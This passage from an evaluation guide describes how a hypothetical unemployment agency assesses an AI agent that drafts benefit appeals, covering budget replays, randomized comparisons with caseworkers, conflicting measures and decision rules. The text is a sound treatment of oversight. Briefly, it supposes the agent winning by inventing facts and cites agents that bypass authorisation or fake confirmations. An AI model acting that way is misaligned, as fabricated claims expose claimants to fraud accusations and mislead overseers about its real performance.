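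McNemar's test allows for this randomness, but someone reading the 44 files might invent a reason for a difference that was only luck. The agency therefore reruns each of those appeals five times with each budget before anyone reads the files. In 15 of the appeals, the agent wins nearly every time with the large budget and almost never with the small one, and 11 of those 15 concern resignations. With the small budget, the agent had usually stopped after one short interview. The agency doesn't use the reruns to revise its estimate of eight points, because it chose these appeals for having different results under the two budgets.

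### A live comparison that takes most of a year

The agency would need about 1,600 randomly assigned appeals per group to detect a five-point difference between the agent and the caseworkers. That is 3,200 of its 4,000 appeals, or nearly ten months' work, and the caseworkers can take only 400. If they took 400 and the agent took the other 3,600, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more.

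The caseworkers' time is better spent on resignation cases, of which there are about 800 a year. A lottery can assign half of these to the caseworkers and leave the rest with the agent. With 400 cases in each group, the comparison can reliably detect only gaps of ten points or more, but a gap that large is plausible if about half of the agent's resignation files are inadequate.

During the trial, the state may change how it decides appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google tool that drafts rulings for a human official to approve. The contract requires state workers to judge at least 90% of its decisions correct. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, problems Nevada's agency says it has fixed. If a state introduced such a tool halfway through the trial, both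 groups would face it, so the live comparison would still be fair. But the simulated tribunal would be out of date, and the agency would have to repeat the replay.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose reviewers pass nearly every file, but the agent's success rate falls from 50% to 42% in one quarter. With 1,000 appeals, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about three points. The agent may be getting weaker cases, or officials may have become stricter. The agent may also be writing good appeals but preparing claimants badly for the hearing, which the reviewers don't see.

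The next check is whether the success rate also fell for the caseworkers' clients and for claimants across the state. The caseworkers handle only about 100 of these appeals a quarter, so the statewide figure is more reliable. If everyone did worse, the cause is probably not the agent. If only the agent's clients did worse, someone should listen to recordings of the hearings they lost and add whatever was missing to the grading sheet.

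If the agent wins 60% of its appeals but reviewers fail a third of its files, most cases may be easy, or hearing officers may be finding facts that the agent missed. Worse, the agent may be winning by cheating. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes agents that complete tasks by bypassing authorisation or making up confirmations, and notes that benchmarks based only on results give these agents full credit. An agent could win the resignation case by writing that the worker had objected to the pay cut when she never said so.

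The agency should therefore trace each factual claim in a sample of winning appeals back to the claimant or a document. If the facts are sound, it can rerun the cases with a one-line appeal as a baseline. If most of those appeals win too, the agency should look at how the agent does in harder cases, though the files remain inadequate whatever these checks show.

The agency finds a conflict between its client survey and the replay. In the survey, 90% of claimants say they are satisfied, but the replay indicates that the agent would apparently have won eight more appeals in every hundred with the larger budget. Like Anthropic's volunteers, the claimants may not have noticed the difference. But the replay could also be wrong, for example if the simulated tribunal is biased toward longer appeals.

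To find out, caseworkers read both versions of the 15 appeals in which the large budget consistently did better. They aren't told which version is which, and they prefer the large-budget one in 13 appeals, usually because it contains evidence the other lacks, so the gap is probably real. If they had seen no difference, or praised only the style, the agency would have needed to fix the tribunal before relying on the replay.

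### Decision rules and the cost of errors

The agency wrote these rules before the assessment. More than one can apply, because different kinds of appeal may need different treatment.

| Decision | When to take it | Who pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The whole interval for inadequate files is below 10%, and no conflict between measures is unexplained | Claimants who lose appeals they could have won |
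| Raise the budget | The likely extra wins are worth more than the extra computing | The agency's funders |
| Send cases to a human | A recognisable kind of appeal probably exceeds the 10% limit | Other people who need a caseworker |
| Withdraw the agent | It makes up facts, the whole interval is above 10%, or attempts to fix it fail | Claimants left without an advocate, and the developer |

The agency should raise the budget now. Doing so costs $5 more per appeal, or $20,000 a year. If a win is worth $5,000 to a claimant, the change is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and the low end of the replay's interval is nearly two points. If the replay is misleading, funders lose $20,000. If the eight-point gain is real and the agency waits a year for live evidence, about 320 people lose appeals they would have won.

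Resignation cases meet the rule for sending cases to a human, but the caseworkers can take only half of them. The lottery decides which claimants get a caseworker, and the agent handles the rest with the larger budget. After a month, the agency grades a fresh sample of the agent's cases. If more than 10% are still clearly inadequate, the agency should stop using the agent for resignations, even though some claimants may then have to wait for help or appeal alone.

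For the other 3,200 appeals, the agency has found no sign of a problem, but 80 files are too few to put the whole interval below 10%. It should keep using the agent while it grades more files, and set a three-month deadline for the grading. Without a deadline, the agency could keep using the agent indefinitely on the grounds that it hasn't been proven inadequate, and claimants would bear the risk.

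Withdrawing the agent altogether would leave about 3,600 people a year without an advocate, since the caseworkers can't replace it. An agent that is sometimes careless may still be better than no advocate. But an agent that makes up facts can leave its clients worse off than if they had appealed alone, because the state may demand the money back and accuse them of fraud. Afane and colleagues describe how an automated system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. Many had wages or tax refunds seized before the errors came to light. If the agency finds made-up facts in more than an isolated case, it should withdraw the agent at once, even if its success rate is high.

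These decisions protect future clients, but the agent has already handled about 800 resignation cases this year. The caseworkers should start with those it lost most recently, because some of the claimants may still have time to appeal to a higher tribunal.
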